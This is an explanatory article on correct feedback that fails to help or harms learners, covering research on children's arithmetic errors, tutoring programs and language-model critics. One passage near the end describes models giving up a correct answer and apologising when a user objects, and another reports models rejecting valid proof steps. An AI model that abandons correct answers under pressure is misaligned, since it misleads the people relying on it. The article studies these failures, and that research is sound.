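# Correct but mismatched oversight feedback: when accurate corrections fail to help or make models worse

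## What it means for correct feedback to be mismatched

Feedback is information about an attempt at a task that is given to whoever made the attempt or used in their later training. Teachers give it to pupils, compilers give it to programmers, and AI developers give it to language models, either to get a better second answer or to train the model. Feedback is mismatched when it is correct but leaves the recipient no better off, or worse off, because it does not address what produced the mistake or because the recipient cannot use it. Reliably telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones is therefore only part of correcting it.

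### A child's subtraction

A child works out 45 − 27 and writes 22 instead of 18, because she subtracted the smaller digit from the larger in each column (7 − 5 and 4 − 2). *Diagnosis can Help in Intelligent Tutoring* (Nicolson, 1992) uses the same sum to explain a program that diagnosed children's subtraction errors. The paper describes "smaller from larger" as a beginner's error, a sign that the child does not know what to do when a column would come out negative.

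Suppose the teacher replies, "The answer is 18." This is true, and it tells the child that 22 was wrong and gives her the answer to one problem. A resourceful child might work backwards from 18 to the method, but the reply doesn't help her do so. If she doesn't manage it, she will go on to 52 − 38 and write 26 instead of 14.

"Check your addition facts" is an instruction, so it is sound or unsound rather than true or false, and as general advice it is sound. A child who answered 22 to 45 − 27 and took it as a hint to check her answer by adding would find that 22 + 27 is 49, not 45, and learn that something had gone wrong. But her number facts are fine. Seven minus five is two and four minus two is two, so drilling those facts would not change her answer.

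"You swapped the digits in the units column" is true and correctly identifies where the error is and which step went wrong. It is the only one of the three replies that addresses the cause. It could teach her that order matters in subtraction, but whether it also helps her get to 18 depends on why she swapped the digits.

Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, proposed that the child lacks the rule for borrowing when the top digit is too small. She therefore subtracts the bottom digit from the top as usual and reaches 5 − 7, which she cannot do, so she improvises. She might swap the digits, write 0 because taking seven apples from five leaves none (which makes the answer 20), or give up on the sum. All three responses come from the same missing rule, so a child who is told only not to swap may switch to another. VanLehn, in *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences*, reports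 that children do replace one systematic error with another within short periods, which he calls bug migration.

Conversely, different gaps can lead to the same swap. A child who remembers to reduce the 4 to 3 but forgets to add ten to the 5 still faces 5 − 7. If she swaps, she writes 12. "You swapped the digits" is true of her too, but she needs a different lesson from the child who never thought of borrowing. Brown and VanLehn presented their theory as work in progress, and considered its account of how the gaps arise weaker than its account of the improvising. The example holds even if the theory is wrong in detail, because it requires only that a true description of a wrong step can leave open why the child took it.

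Brown and VanLehn distinguish bugs, which are systematic enough to predict the digits of a child's wrong answers across a whole test, from slips, where the child did something she did not intend. A slip may not reflect a gap in her knowledge, so "that's wrong, look again" may be all she needs. Nicolson conjectured that the same feedback could do lasting damage to a weaker child, who might respond by inventing a faulty fix that is then hard to remove.

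### The parties and the cause

An *overseer* is a person, model or program that judges and corrects the work of a *solver*. In this example, the teacher is the overseer and the child is the solver. AI developers automate the overseer's role with a *critic* or a *verifier*. A critic is a model that judges a solver's output and may explain what is wrong with it. A verifier is a program or model, such as a test suite or a proof checker, that checks whether an output is right.

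*Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon et al., 2024) compares correcting a language model to treating a patient. The language model is the patient, the critic is the doctor who diagnoses, and a "refine model" administers the treatment. However, the paper's formal definition of a critic doesn't require a diagnosis. A critic is any function that takes a task *x* and an output *ŷ* and returns feedback *c*. The paper's simplest example returns only "good" or "bad", which can detect an error but not diagnose it. Detection establishes that there is an error, location where it appears, and *diagnosis* what caused it.

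The *cause of an error* is the feature of the solver or its situation which, if changed, would have prevented the error. If the child is taught the borrowing rule, her answer changes from 22 to the correct 18, so her not knowing the rule caused the error. Improving her recall of addition facts would leave the answer at 22, and forbidding her to swap digits might only change it to 20, which is also wrong. The solver's situation matters for AI systems, since a model may write broken code merely because nobody showed it the current version of a library.

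Feedback here means any information about an attempt that goes to the solver or into its training, whatever the effect. *Focus on Formative Feedback* (Shute, 2008), a review of the educational research, defines formative feedback more narrowly, as information intended to modify the learner's thinking or behaviour to improve learning, and adds that feedback with negative effects on learning is not formative. That definition suits a guide to good practice, but it would exclude the harmful feedback that a study of failures needs to examine.

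### Truth, location, cause and usability

Correct feedback may not show where the error is, may show where it is but not what caused it, or may explain the cause in a form the recipient can't act on. Shute's list of feedback types distinguishes several of these cases. Telling the child the right answer is "correct response" feedback, circling the units column in red would be "error flagging", and telling her that she swapped the digits falls under "bugs/misconceptions". Shute specifies only for this last type that someone has to analyse the error first.

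Knowing where an error is doesn't always reveal why it was made, because one visible error can have several causes. *Ceci n'est pas une explication* (2026), on AI systems that teach languages, describes a learner who uses the wrong past form of a verb. She may not know the verb's forms, may have misread what the context called for, or may have overlooked the agreement with the subject. A teacher can be certain that the verb is wrong and still not know which lesson to give, and the wrong lesson can strengthen the misconception.

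*An investigation of computer coaching for informal learning activities* (Burton and Brown, 1979) contains an early account of what makes feedback usable. Burton and Brown call a bug constructive if the student has enough information to work out what caused the error and correct it, and non-constructive if she does not. On this view, a coach's main task is to supply the information that makes a non-constructive bug constructive. They contrast "that's not grammatical", which could mean almost anything, with a rule about subject and verb that a speaker can apply.

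Whether feedback is usable depends on who receives it. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li et al., 2026) examines whether the critiques in existing datasets contain enough information to repair an answer without going back to the source material. One critique of a summary was that it should include the African Union's response, with no description of what that response was. A recipient with the article can look this up, but one with only the summary cannot and may invent something. By this standard, 47% of the critiques in an OpenAI summarisation dataset and 90% in a dataset on video questions were not constructive. These shares would presumably be lower for a recipient with access to the source.

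A solver can also get clear and accurate guidance and still not follow it. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) let a solver attempt a problem up to ten times. After each failure, a second model, which could see the correct answer and often a full solution, wrote guidance without revealing the answer. Among the errors that remained, they distinguished cases where the guidance was wrong, ambiguous or missed the key faulty step from cases where it was clear and accurate but the solver failed to incorporate it. The second kind, which they call feedback resistance, was more common. They ruled out some obvious explanations, such as overconfidence, but did not find the cause.

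Mismatched feedback differs from false feedback ("you swapped the digits in the tens column and nowhere else") and from noisy feedback, which is right on average but wrong in some unpredictable share of cases, as when tired raters press the wrong button. More careful checking reduces falsehood and averaging over more raters reduces noise, but neither fixes a mismatch. A teacher can give the correct answer to each of a thousand sums and never mention borrowing. The line between mismatched and false feedback is not always sharp. If the teacher who advises the child to check her addition facts means that weak addition caused the error, the advice rests on a false diagnosis even though nothing in its wording is untrue.

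### Second attempts and changed weights

In *refinement*, the solver reads the overseer's feedback and tries again, but its weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine its behaviour) don't change. Pan and colleagues call this post-hoc correction. In training-time correction, the feedback changes the weights, through *fine-tuning* on corrected examples or through reinforcement learning from a score. Pan and colleagues also describe an intermediate case, in which feedback steers the solver while it is producing its output.

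Mismatched feedback has different effects on a second attempt and in training. A solver making a second attempt can ignore a correction that does not help, and any harm from the correction is limited to that task. Training, by contrast, moves the weights toward whatever the feedback rewards, whether or not it helps, and the change carries over to tasks the feedback was not about.

Some systems combine the two, which makes their results harder to interpret. In *Reason, Reward, Refine*, Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on physics problems. GPT-4o found the first wrong step in a solution and classified the error as a misreading of the problem, a wrong principle or a miscalculation. Depending on the class, the small model then received an instruction to reread the problem, a set of retrieved formulas or a correct computation, and revised its solution. The revision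 scored 1 if it had no errors and *e*/(*n* + 1) otherwise, where *e* is the position of its first wrong step and *n* is the number of steps. This score was used to update the model's weights. At test time the model worked alone, so the reported accuracies measure the trained weights. How often the feedback improved the revision itself is unknown, because the researchers did not log accuracy between the first attempt and the second.

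### Three meanings of "worse"

When a study reports that feedback made a model worse, this can mean worse than with no feedback, worse than before training, or worse than with some other feedback. The last comparison does not by itself show harm, because both kinds of feedback may have improved the model.

Cen and colleagues measured the difference using critiques of machine-written video captions. Trained annotators wrote the critiques, pointing out each error and how to fix it. The researchers then used a language model to remove the fixes, so that "the man is wearing black, not white" became "the man is not wearing white". They trained the same open model on each version of the critiques and scored the captions it produced by their overlap with reference captions.

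| Training | Caption score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.7 |
| Corrected captions only | 12.0 |
| With critiques, fixes removed | 13.4 |
| With full critiques | 18.2 |

Removing the fixes lowered performance by 4.8 points, so critiques without fixes were clearly worse than full ones. They were no worse than no training, and the model trained on them did slightly better than the one trained on captions alone. But the captions-only model also lacked the labels marking which of two captions was better, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the critiques. Some of the 4.8-point drop may also come from false critiques rather than mismatched ones, because when a critique contained only suggestions, the instructions for removing the fixes replaced it with a false statement that the caption needed no edits.

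A solver may improve on a second attempt simply because it has had another try. To tell whether the content of the feedback helped or hurt, a study should compare a retry with feedback to both the first attempt and a retry given no new information.

### Four questions to ask of a study

1. Was the feedback true?
2. Did the researchers vary the mismatch, or only infer it from the results?
3. What did they compare the feedback with?
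4. Did performance fall, and on which measure?

*CriticGEC* (2026), a study of correcting grammatical errors in Chinese, does well on most of these criteria. Its researchers controlled the mismatch by giving a solver either a critic's full explanation or only a message saying whether its answer was correct, and compared both with the solver working alone. Full critiques raised the main score from 19.03 to 46.44 on one test set. Compared with no feedback, the bare message slightly raised recall, the share of real errors that the solver corrected, but sharply lowered precision, the share of its corrections that were right. The message could signal that something had to change but didn't identify what. The study is weakest on whether the feedback was true, because the verdicts came from a trained critic that can make mistakes.

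Jaiswal and colleagues, by contrast, only inferred mismatch. Wrong principles accounted for 38.6% of one model's incorrect answers on a physics benchmark before training and 66.1% after. They suggest that feedback which misses the actual source of a failure can introduce new errors. This is plausible, but they did not test the three kinds of feedback separately, and they note that GPT-4o may sometimes have misclassified the error and so sent the wrong kind. The model's overall accuracy on that benchmark still rose from 30.6% to 49.6%.

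An experiment's design may also prevent it from showing a fall in accuracy. Jiang and colleagues gave the solver feedback and another attempt only when its answer was wrong, and kept every correct answer, so accuracy could never drop from one round to the next. They could therefore count *recoveries*, failures that feedback turns into successes, but not *disruptions*, successes that feedback turns into failures.

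## Tutoring: accurate feedback that lowered children's scores

Psychologists have long compared people who receive feedback with people who do not, which can show a loss as well as a gain. Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance*, pooled 607 of these comparisons, with 23,663 observations. They expressed each result as *d*, the average score with feedback minus the average score without it, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average). The mean *d* was 0.41. If scores follow a bell curve, this means the average person with feedback scored higher than about 66% of the people without it.

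But *d* was negative in more than a third of the comparisons, meaning the people who got feedback did worse. Kluger and DeNisi found that chance could not account for these results, although small studies produce some negative results by chance even when a treatment works. Whether the feedback reported success or failure also made no difference on average.

Researchers had seen such losses before and mostly ignored them. *Feedback Interventions*, a shorter article Kluger and DeNisi published two years later, describes a mechanical device that showed students whether their answers to multiple-choice questions were right. Its promoter, Pressey, reported in 1950 that it improved learning in most cases but reduced it in others, such as Russian vocabulary. The feedback was accurate in both, assuming the device had the right answer key. An influential 1956 review reported only the improvements.

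The comparisons behind the one-third figure cover many kinds of information about performance, including praise and destructive criticism, and some of this feedback may have failed for reasons unrelated to what caused the errors. The figure is therefore not an estimate of how often feedback is mismatched.

### Attention to the task and attention to the self

In Kluger and DeNisi's explanation, people regulate their behaviour by comparing feedback with a goal and trying to close the gap. Their attention is limited, so they act only on the gaps they attend to. Feedback can direct their attention to the details of the task, to how hard they are trying, or to themselves, including whether they are clever or what the teacher thinks of them. Kluger and DeNisi predict that feedback becomes less effective as attention moves toward the self, because worrying about oneself takes mental resources away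 from the task and causes emotions that interfere with it.

Some of their data fit this. Feedback had weaker effects when it included praise or destructive criticism, both of which probably draw attention to the self. It worked better when it came with a clear goal, which keeps attention on the task. It also worked better on simple or familiar tasks, so the people who probably needed feedback most benefited least. But Kluger and DeNisi admit that they have no good theory for classifying tasks this way, and the 1998 article covers motivation, not learning.

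### What the child already knows

Emily Fyfe, a psychologist then at Vanderbilt University, found almost the opposite pattern in children learning mathematics. Her thesis, *The Effects of Feedback During Exploratory Mathematics Problem Solving*, describes two experiments in which feedback helped children who knew little about a type of problem and hurt children who knew more. But these children already differed in knowledge before the experiments, and they may also have differed in motivation or intelligence. To test whether knowledge itself made the difference, Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson (2015), in *Feedback Both Helps and Hinders Learning*, taught it to a randomly chosen group of children.

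A typical problem was 4 + 5 + 3 = 4 + __. The answer is 8, but many children read the equals sign as an instruction to calculate, so they write 12, the sum of the numbers to its left, or 16, the sum of all the numbers.

The first experiment used 108 second- and third-grade children who had solved none of four such problems beforehand. About half had a short lesson in one correct method: add up the complete side, then count up from the number on the other side until the two match. The others spent the time on an unrelated adding task. Every child then worked through 12 problems one-on-one with Fyfe. In each group, about half the children were told after every problem whether their answer was right, and the rest got no feedback. A few minutes later, the children took an eight-question test. The analysis left out nine children who had solved a problem correctly without the lesson.

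| | Score with feedback | Score without feedback | Effect of feedback (partial η²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson in a correct method | 62% | 81% | .05 |
| No lesson | 50% | 18% | .12 |

Partial η² is the share of the variation in scores associated with feedback, after removing the variation that other factors explain. By convention, .06 is a medium effect and .14 a large one. The test statistics convert to a *d* of roughly −0.6 for the children who had the lesson and +1.0 for those who did not. The difference between these two effects was large (partial η² = .15) and very unlikely to be due to chance.

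Children who had the lesson outscored the others by 63 points without feedback but by only 12 points with it, a gap small enough to be chance. Among children who had the lesson, those who got feedback did worse than similar children to whom Fyfe gave none. They did not do worse than before the experiment, since they had all started from zero. A second test, of whether the children understood the equals sign, showed no effect of feedback in either group.

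The feedback was accurate about each child's answer, but not always about her method. On 6% of problems, a child used a correct method, made an arithmetic mistake and was told that her answer was wrong. She could reasonably conclude that the method was wrong. These cases are a small example of feedback that doesn't match the cause of an error, but they don't explain the result, which held when the researchers excluded the 12 children who had more than one such case.

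### Giving the answer, at once or at the end

The children may have needed more feedback than just whether they were right. In the second experiment, all 101 children had the lesson. Some then received no feedback, some heard after each problem whether they were right and what the correct answer was, and some got the same feedback only after finishing all 12 problems. The analysis excluded six children who could not learn the method.

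| | No feedback | After each problem | After all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems | 83% | 78% | 71% |
| Understanding the equals sign | 53% | 41% | 40% |

Feedback that included the correct answer still lowered children's scores, whether it came after each problem or at the end. On the test of understanding, both kinds of feedback had a negative effect (partial η² of .05 and .06). On the problem-solving test, 40% of the children got every question right, so the researchers compared the odds of a perfect score instead of testing the difference in average scores. Those odds were 0.31 times as high with feedback after each problem as with no feedback, and 0.13 times as high with feedback at the end. Both differences were statistically significant, but the 0.31 figure makes the effect look larger than the five-point gap in averages does, and that gap is no larger than the standard error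 of either average.

### Three explanations and the trial-by-trial data

Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson suggest that feedback may lead a child to abandon a method that works. They could check this because they had asked every child how she solved each problem. In the first experiment, children who had the lesson used a correct method on 77% of the main practice problems with feedback and 90% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance (*p* = .06). Feedback also led children to try more kinds of incorrect method, whether or not they had had the lesson. Trying other methods is useful for a child who has no correct one. Nine of the 22 children with neither lesson nor feedback stuck with one wrong method on all nine main problems, and no child in the other groups did. A child who already has a correct method has less to gain from trying others, and practising wrong methods may make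 her more likely to choose one later.

The second experiment seems to support this. Children who got feedback after each problem tried an average of 1.0 kinds of incorrect method, against 0.4 for those who got none. But children who were due to get feedback only at the end averaged 0.8 before receiving any. Unless expecting feedback changed how they worked, they must have tried more than the no-feedback group because of chance differences between the children in each group. Such differences could also explain part of the higher average among children with immediate feedback, and part of the fall in test scores, although the groups had matched on the screening test.

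If the drop in scores after delayed feedback is real, switching methods during practice cannot fully explain it, as Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson point out. Another possibility is that the feedback is redundant. A child who has learned a method gets most problems right, so most of the feedback repeats what she already knows, but processing it still uses working memory she could be using to learn. This explanation fits the delayed condition better because the feedback is just as redundant when it comes at the end. However, among children who had the lesson, feedback did not significantly change how difficult they found the task in either experiment.

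The remaining explanation is close to Kluger and DeNisi's. A child who has just learned a method expects to do well, so being told she is wrong may upset her more than it would a child who never expected to succeed. She may then lose confidence in the method and go back to her old one. In the second experiment, the researchers asked the children whether the task made them feel smart, nice, good at the problems and like a good student. Feedback made no significant difference to their answers. But 82% of the children chose the positive answer every time, so the questions could hardly have detected a loss of confidence.

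The trial-by-trial data therefore give some support to the idea that children abandon a correct method, but none to the other two ideas. Both measures were crude, so the data do not rule those two out.

### When the computer gave the feedback

Fyfe's dissertation, *Is that correct?*, adds two experiments in which every child again learned a correct method first. In a classroom, feedback again did harm. In the last experiment, Fyfe removed the experimenter and had the computer alone give the feedback, and the effect became positive.

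Prior knowledge alone does not easily explain this result, because these children also knew a method. Redundancy explains it even less well, since a correct answer on a screen is as redundant as one that a person reads out. The dissertation suggests that attention to the self plays a role. On that view, prior knowledge makes a child vulnerable to feedback, but the feedback harms her only if she can be wrong in front of someone.

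*The Benefits of Computer-Generated Feedback for Mathematics Problem Solving* (Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson, 2016) compared the same three conditions, but with feedback from a computer instead of a person. On a test the next day, children averaged 86% with feedback after each problem, 78% with feedback at the end and 65% with none. The What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews education research for the US government, rated the study as meeting its standards "with reservations" because of problems with the random assignment. According to its review, the computer showed the correct answer beside the child's own but never stated whether the child was right. Children in the earlier experiment were told both the correct answer and whether they were right, and this difference may have affected the results as much as the absence of a person did.

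Prior knowledge could also explain some of the reversal. Children without feedback averaged 65% in the computer study and 83% in the earlier one. The two tests were given after different delays and may not be comparable, but if the children in the computer study had a weaker grasp of the method, they had more to gain from feedback.

Later studies do not settle which explanation is right. Merrick and Fyfe's *The benefits of live in person feedback on children's mathematics performance* compared feedback from a computer, from a computer with a person on a video call, and from a person in the room, among 150 children aged 6 to 8. As the title indicates, having the person in the room helped, so a human presence does not always do harm.

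Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson had also suggested a way to test the idea that failure threatens a child's self-image. If some children were told that the task is hard, being wrong would not surprise them, and feedback might start to help. Fyfe and Brown (2020), in *This is easy, you can do it!*, manipulated expectations in this way and found that feedback had negative effects when teachers set low expectations, the opposite of the suggested result.

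The harm also appeared outside one-on-one tutoring. *Mathematics Practice without Feedback* (2017) reports an experiment in which 243 children practised in small groups in their classrooms after a lesson in a correct method. Feedback after each problem produced the best performance during practice, but more of the children who practised without feedback had mastered the material a week later. A teacher who judged only by the practice session would have chosen the wrong condition. This may be the classroom experiment from the dissertation, so it should not count as an independent replication.

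All of these experiments used the same narrow type of problem, and Fyfe worked on every one. In other research, prior knowledge more often makes feedback useless than harmful. Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson cite a study of undergraduates learning statistics in which feedback helped students who knew little, while those who knew more did equally well without it. The feedback in their own experiments was also minimal, and they note that feedback on the specific error had helped children with subtraction.

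### What could carry over to language models

None of these experiments involved a language model, so any application to one is an analogy. The mechanism most likely to carry over is the abandonment of a correct method after feedback, because it doesn't depend on feelings. It requires only a solver with several methods available and a message that does not distinguish a slip from a bad method. A model that is told "wrong" after an arithmetic slip could discard a sound derivation and start on a worse one. In refinement, though, the damage would end with the task, whereas practising wrong methods has a lasting effect on a child.

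The redundancy explanation, as Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson state it, depends on human working memory. Unnecessary text may also distract a language model, but researchers would have to test that on models.

A threat to self-image depends on human motivation. A model may behave similarly, apologising and giving up a correct answer when a user objects, but training on human text and preferences could produce that behaviour without any concern for how the model appears. In that case, having a computer instead of a person deliver the same message, which may have helped the children, would not help the model.

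Prior knowledge could matter for models too, and its effect is easier to test in them. Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson had to compare different children, because a child who has practised with feedback cannot undo that practice and start again without it. A researcher can run the same model on each problem with and without feedback, and see which problems it solves only without feedback.

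## Tutoring: does diagnosing the error beat reteaching the method?

The children in Fyfe's experiments learned whether they were right, and sometimes what the correct answer was, but nobody explained their mistakes to them. A tutor can go further by diagnosing and explaining a pupil's particular error, or by reteaching the correct method without a diagnosis. Diagnosis takes time and skill, so it is worthwhile only if pupils learn more from it than from reteaching.

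### Errors as faulty procedures

The case for diagnosis starts from the observation that many wrong answers in arithmetic come from a consistent mistake. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a boy whose teacher believed for much of a school year that he made mistakes at random. One word problem required him to add 2,975 and 1,828 miles, and he answered 3,191 instead of 4,803. He had set up the sum correctly, but whenever a column came to ten or more, he wrote down the digit he should have carried and forgot the other one. So 5 + 8 = 13 became 1, 7 + 2 stayed 9, 9 + 8 = 17 became 1, and 2 + 1 stayed 3. The teacher, who saw only the final answer, concluded that he had trouble with word problems as well.

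To find such procedures automatically, Brown and colleagues broke each skill into small steps, such as adding up a column or writing a digit. For each step they wrote a correct version and, on average, two or three faulty ones. Their program swapped in the faulty versions, alone and in combination, and worked through the pupil's problems. It kept any set of faults that reproduced the pupil's answers. Even in 1977, a search through all the faults for addition and subtraction took about two seconds of computing time.

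A diagnosis depends on which problems the pupil has done, because different faulty procedures can produce the same answer. Brown and colleagues built BUGGY, a game in which teachers set sums for a simulated pupil and try to work out what it is doing wrong. One team saw it answer 13 to 17 + 5. They decided that it was adding the carried 1 to the units digit, since 7 + 5 = 12 and 1 + 2 = 3. Adding up all the digits, 1 + 7 + 5, also gives 13. Two more sums they set fitted their theory, but a test problem then refuted it. If they had started tutoring based on that theory, they would have corrected a mistake the pupil was not making.

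Setting more problems does not always show which faulty rule a pupil is using. *Enhancing PIXIE's Tutoring Capabilities* (Moore and Sleeman, 1988) describes PIXIE, an algebra tutor that compared a pupil's answer with the answers that known faulty rules would produce. Some pairs of faulty rules give the same answer whatever numbers the tutor chooses, so Moore and Sleeman extended PIXIE to use the pupil's written working too, and to ask for more of it when there was too little to tell the rules apart.

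Identifying the faulty procedure may not reveal its origin, as with the child who swapped digits. Brown and VanLehn mention pupils who always borrow in subtraction, perhaps because every example they had seen involved borrowing. If so, a few examples without borrowing may help more than a description of the mistake. Brown and colleagues left the reason for a faulty procedure and its remedy to later work.

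### The evidence against diagnosis

The best-known challenge came from Sleeman, Kelly and colleagues (1989), in *Studies of diagnosis and remediation with high school algebra students*. In their experiments, human tutors helped pupils who had made errors in linear algebra. Some tutors identified the type of error and explained why it was wrong (model-based remediation). Others only explained the correct procedure again. According to Nicolson, who summarised the studies, the two groups did equally well, and both did better than a control group that received no remediation. Sleeman and colleagues concluded that a conventional teaching program, which explains the method without diagnosing errors, would be as effective as an intelligent tutor.

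They limited this conclusion to cases where both the original teaching and the remediation are mainly procedural and rule-based. A plausible reason is that a pupil who learns the correct rule for moving a term across an equation can use it in place of her old rule, so her tutor may not need to know what the old rule was. But a pupil who misunderstands what an equation is might learn the new rule and keep the misunderstanding.

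The two kinds of help also overlap. In PIXIE, which Sleeman helped to build, model-based remediation meant commenting on the specific error and then presenting the correct method. Comparing that with reteaching measures what the comment adds, since the pupil is taught the correct method either way. Nicolson pointed out that diagnosing and explaining errors in the algebra studies took a long time, which would have left less time for reteaching. The comment may have helped, but the lost teaching time may have cancelled out the benefit. Differences between human tutors may also have hidden a small effect.

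### Two versions of one program

Nicolson removed the differences between tutors by comparing two versions of his own arithmetic program, SUMIT. He had built the program's catalogue of errors from mistakes children made while using an earlier version. He split a class of nine-year-olds into two groups with matching scores on a written subtraction test. Each child used the program for two 30-minute sessions.

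Both versions sounded a warning after a wrong step and did not let the child continue until she had corrected it. The diagnostic version added a short message about the likely cause, such as Nicolson's example from addition, "Remember to add in the 1 you've carried from the units". The other version displayed "Bad luck, please try again", and explained the correct method only on request or after three errors on the same sum.

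On a written test afterwards, the diagnostic group's average score had risen by 0.75 standard deviations and the other group's by 0.30, but this difference was not statistically significant. The diagnostic group did eliminate significantly more faulty procedures (*p* < .05), in an analysis that left out children who had scored 29 or 30 out of 30 at the start. One child in the diagnostic group went from 5 correct answers to 30.

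This is weak evidence for diagnosis. It comes from one class and an hour of practice per child, and Nicolson says only a few children account for the results. He also says that most of the improvement came from using the program at all, and that diagnosis was secondary.

He also did not quite compare diagnosis with reteaching. A child in the non-diagnostic group who made one or two errors on a sum was told only that she was wrong, unless she asked for help, whereas a child in the diagnostic group was told what to do next. "Remember to add in the 1" identifies an error, but it also gives the child a small piece of the correct method when she needs it. A third version of the program, which stated the correct next step after every error without any diagnosis, would have shown whether the diagnosis or the piece of method made the difference.

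### A larger test, with explanations written by a language model

Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) ran a much larger experiment in *Turning Errors into Successes*. They recruited 400 American adults who had failed to write a correct equation for a fencing problem and gave them three more to practise on. In one, a rectangular yard uses 500 feet of fencing and has a 10-foot gate that needs none, so the equation is 2*x* + 2*y* − 10 = 500.

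Participants were randomly assigned to four groups. After each attempt, the first group saw only the correct equation and whether they were right. The second group also saw a prewritten explanation of the equation, with a diagram. The third group saw all of this and, when they were wrong, two or three sentences about their own error written by the language model Gemini 3.5 Flash. The fourth group chatted with the same model, which was told to withhold the answer and lead them to it with questions. If they had not reached the answer after six replies from the model, it gave them the answer.

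| Feedback | Score on practised skills | Minutes of practice | Rated helpfulness (1–6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 41% | 6.8 | 4.2 |
| General explanation | 48% | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| General and personal explanation | 42% | 7.3 | 4.8 |
| Questions from a tutor | 54% | 13.3 | 5.0 |

People who read about their own error scored six points lower than those who read only the general explanation. Chance could easily produce a gap of this size, so the result does not show that the extra sentences did harm. But any benefit is probably small, since the 95% confidence interval extends to an advantage of only about four points. Participants nevertheless tended to rate the personal explanations as more helpful (*p* = .052), so a researcher who relied on ratings could have decided to build them.

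Even the general explanation did not reliably beat the answer alone, although earlier research usually found that explanations help. Asher and colleagues suggest that beginners may not know enough to follow an explanation, and may learn as much by comparing their own equation with the correct one. They also note that students received the personal explanation in addition to the general one, so the personal one may have been redundant or just more to read.

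The result is also uncertain evidence about diagnosis, because the personal explanations pointed out things like a missing term or a wrong coefficient, which locates an error without necessarily diagnosing it.

The questioning tutor came closer to finding the causes of errors. In one conversation that Asher and colleagues reproduce, a participant answered the gate problem with *x* + 2*y* = 500. The participant might not have known how to find the perimeter of a rectangle, or might have misunderstood the gate. The tutor asked for the perimeter without a gate and got the right answer, which ruled out the first possibility. It then asked how the gate changed things, and the participant explained that they had removed the whole side. When the tutor asked whether the gate took up the entire side, the participant corrected the equation. A tutor that had to explain the error right after the first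 attempt would have had to guess which misunderstanding caused it.

The people with this tutor scored nine points higher than the average of the two explanation groups, or 0.24 standard deviations (*p* = .048). Asher and colleagues had predicted no benefit. The gain was limited to questions close to the practice problems, and diagnosis may not have caused it. These participants also got to try again, worked on smaller sub-problems and spent almost twice as long practising. The others might have caught up if they had spent the same time on additional problems.

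### How well language models diagnose errors

A language model can comment on errors that no programmer has catalogued, which removes the main practical limit of SUMIT and PIXIE. But its comments are useful only if it can recognise the errors, and several studies found that models often could not. *TutorGym* (2025) tested four models released in 2024 on steps from existing tutoring programs. None identified more than half of the incorrect steps, the share expected from guessing.

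In *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest*, Yasir, Li and colleagues (2026) asked seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3, to judge whether single steps in logic proofs were optimal, valid but roundabout, or incorrect. The researchers had mapped every valid derivation, so they knew the right verdict for each step. They measured performance on each category with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that drops when a model misses steps in the category or wrongly places others there. The models averaged between 0.94 and 0.99 on optimal steps, but scored between 0 and 0.76 on roundabout steps and between 0.04 and 0.55 on incorrect ones.

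Llama 3.3 rejected 91% of the valid but roundabout steps, which could cause the kind of harm Fyfe found in children who already knew a correct method. Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted 71% of the incorrect steps. Showing the models an expert's solution made almost no difference.

The design probably made these models look worse than they would with real students. Each model played both student and tutor, so it was judging its own mistakes. A model that doesn't notice an invalid inference when making it is likely to miss it again when checking. Most of these models are also much weaker than current ones.

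Yasir and colleagues also had two people rate a sample of the feedback. It scored lowest on identifying the error and on giving the student something to act on. In one example, the simulated student turned "not (not G and B)" into "G and B", which is invalid. The model, acting as a fellow student, praised this step. Then, acting as a teacher reviewing that praise, it advised using De Morgan's law before the double-negation step. De Morgan's law was the right next move, but the wording implied that the student's step was premature rather than invalid, so a student could follow the advice and still make the same mistake on the next proof.

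Yasir and colleagues conclude that a correct verdict does not reliably lead to usable feedback. But they say they would need many more ratings to analyse the cases where a model judged the step correctly and still gave poor advice.

*Beyond Score Accuracy* (Zhao, Jiao and Xu, 2026) compared comments by instructors and three low-cost models on 3,041 answers by real university students to computer science questions. The models' grades correlated well with the instructors' (around 0.8), but the comments differed much more. On answers that instructors had graded 0 to 2 out of 10, 31.5% of the instructors' comments pointed out a misconception, compared with 5 to 7% of the models'. The models mostly listed what was missing and suggested improvements.

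These figures probably overstate the difference in diagnostic ability between the instructors and the models. Zhao and colleagues counted a comment as identifying a misconception if it contained words such as "confus" or "incorrect". The instructors wrote 59 words on average and the models 23 to 28, so the instructors had more chances to use one of those words. Nobody established how many of the weak answers contained a misconception rather than an omission. The models were also filling in a grading form with scores for coverage, reasoning and terminology, so the comparison doesn't measure what they could find if asked for a diagnosis.

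Sometimes a conversation doesn't contain enough evidence to diagnose an error. *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue* (Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pupil who chose 14 as the answer to 7². The human tutor's label was that he confused squaring with doubling, while the label from the paper's model was that he multiplied the base by the exponent. Both explain the 14. Asking him for 7³ might have separated them, since multiplying the base by the exponent would give 21. Instead, the tutor told him that 7² means 7 × 7, he answered 49, and they moved on. Reteaching was enough for him to get that problem right, but the conversation doesn't show what he would do with a cube.

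### Whether a tutor can use a diagnosis

Expert teachers seem to make better choices about how to respond to a mistake than models do on their own. Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making*, worked with four experienced maths teachers to break down these choices. The teachers identify the error, choose a strategy and decide what the strategy should achieve. Raters preferred the replies GPT-4 wrote with the teachers' choices to those it wrote without them, and they rated its replies far lower when the choices were random. A mismatched plan can therefore make a capable model's reply worse.

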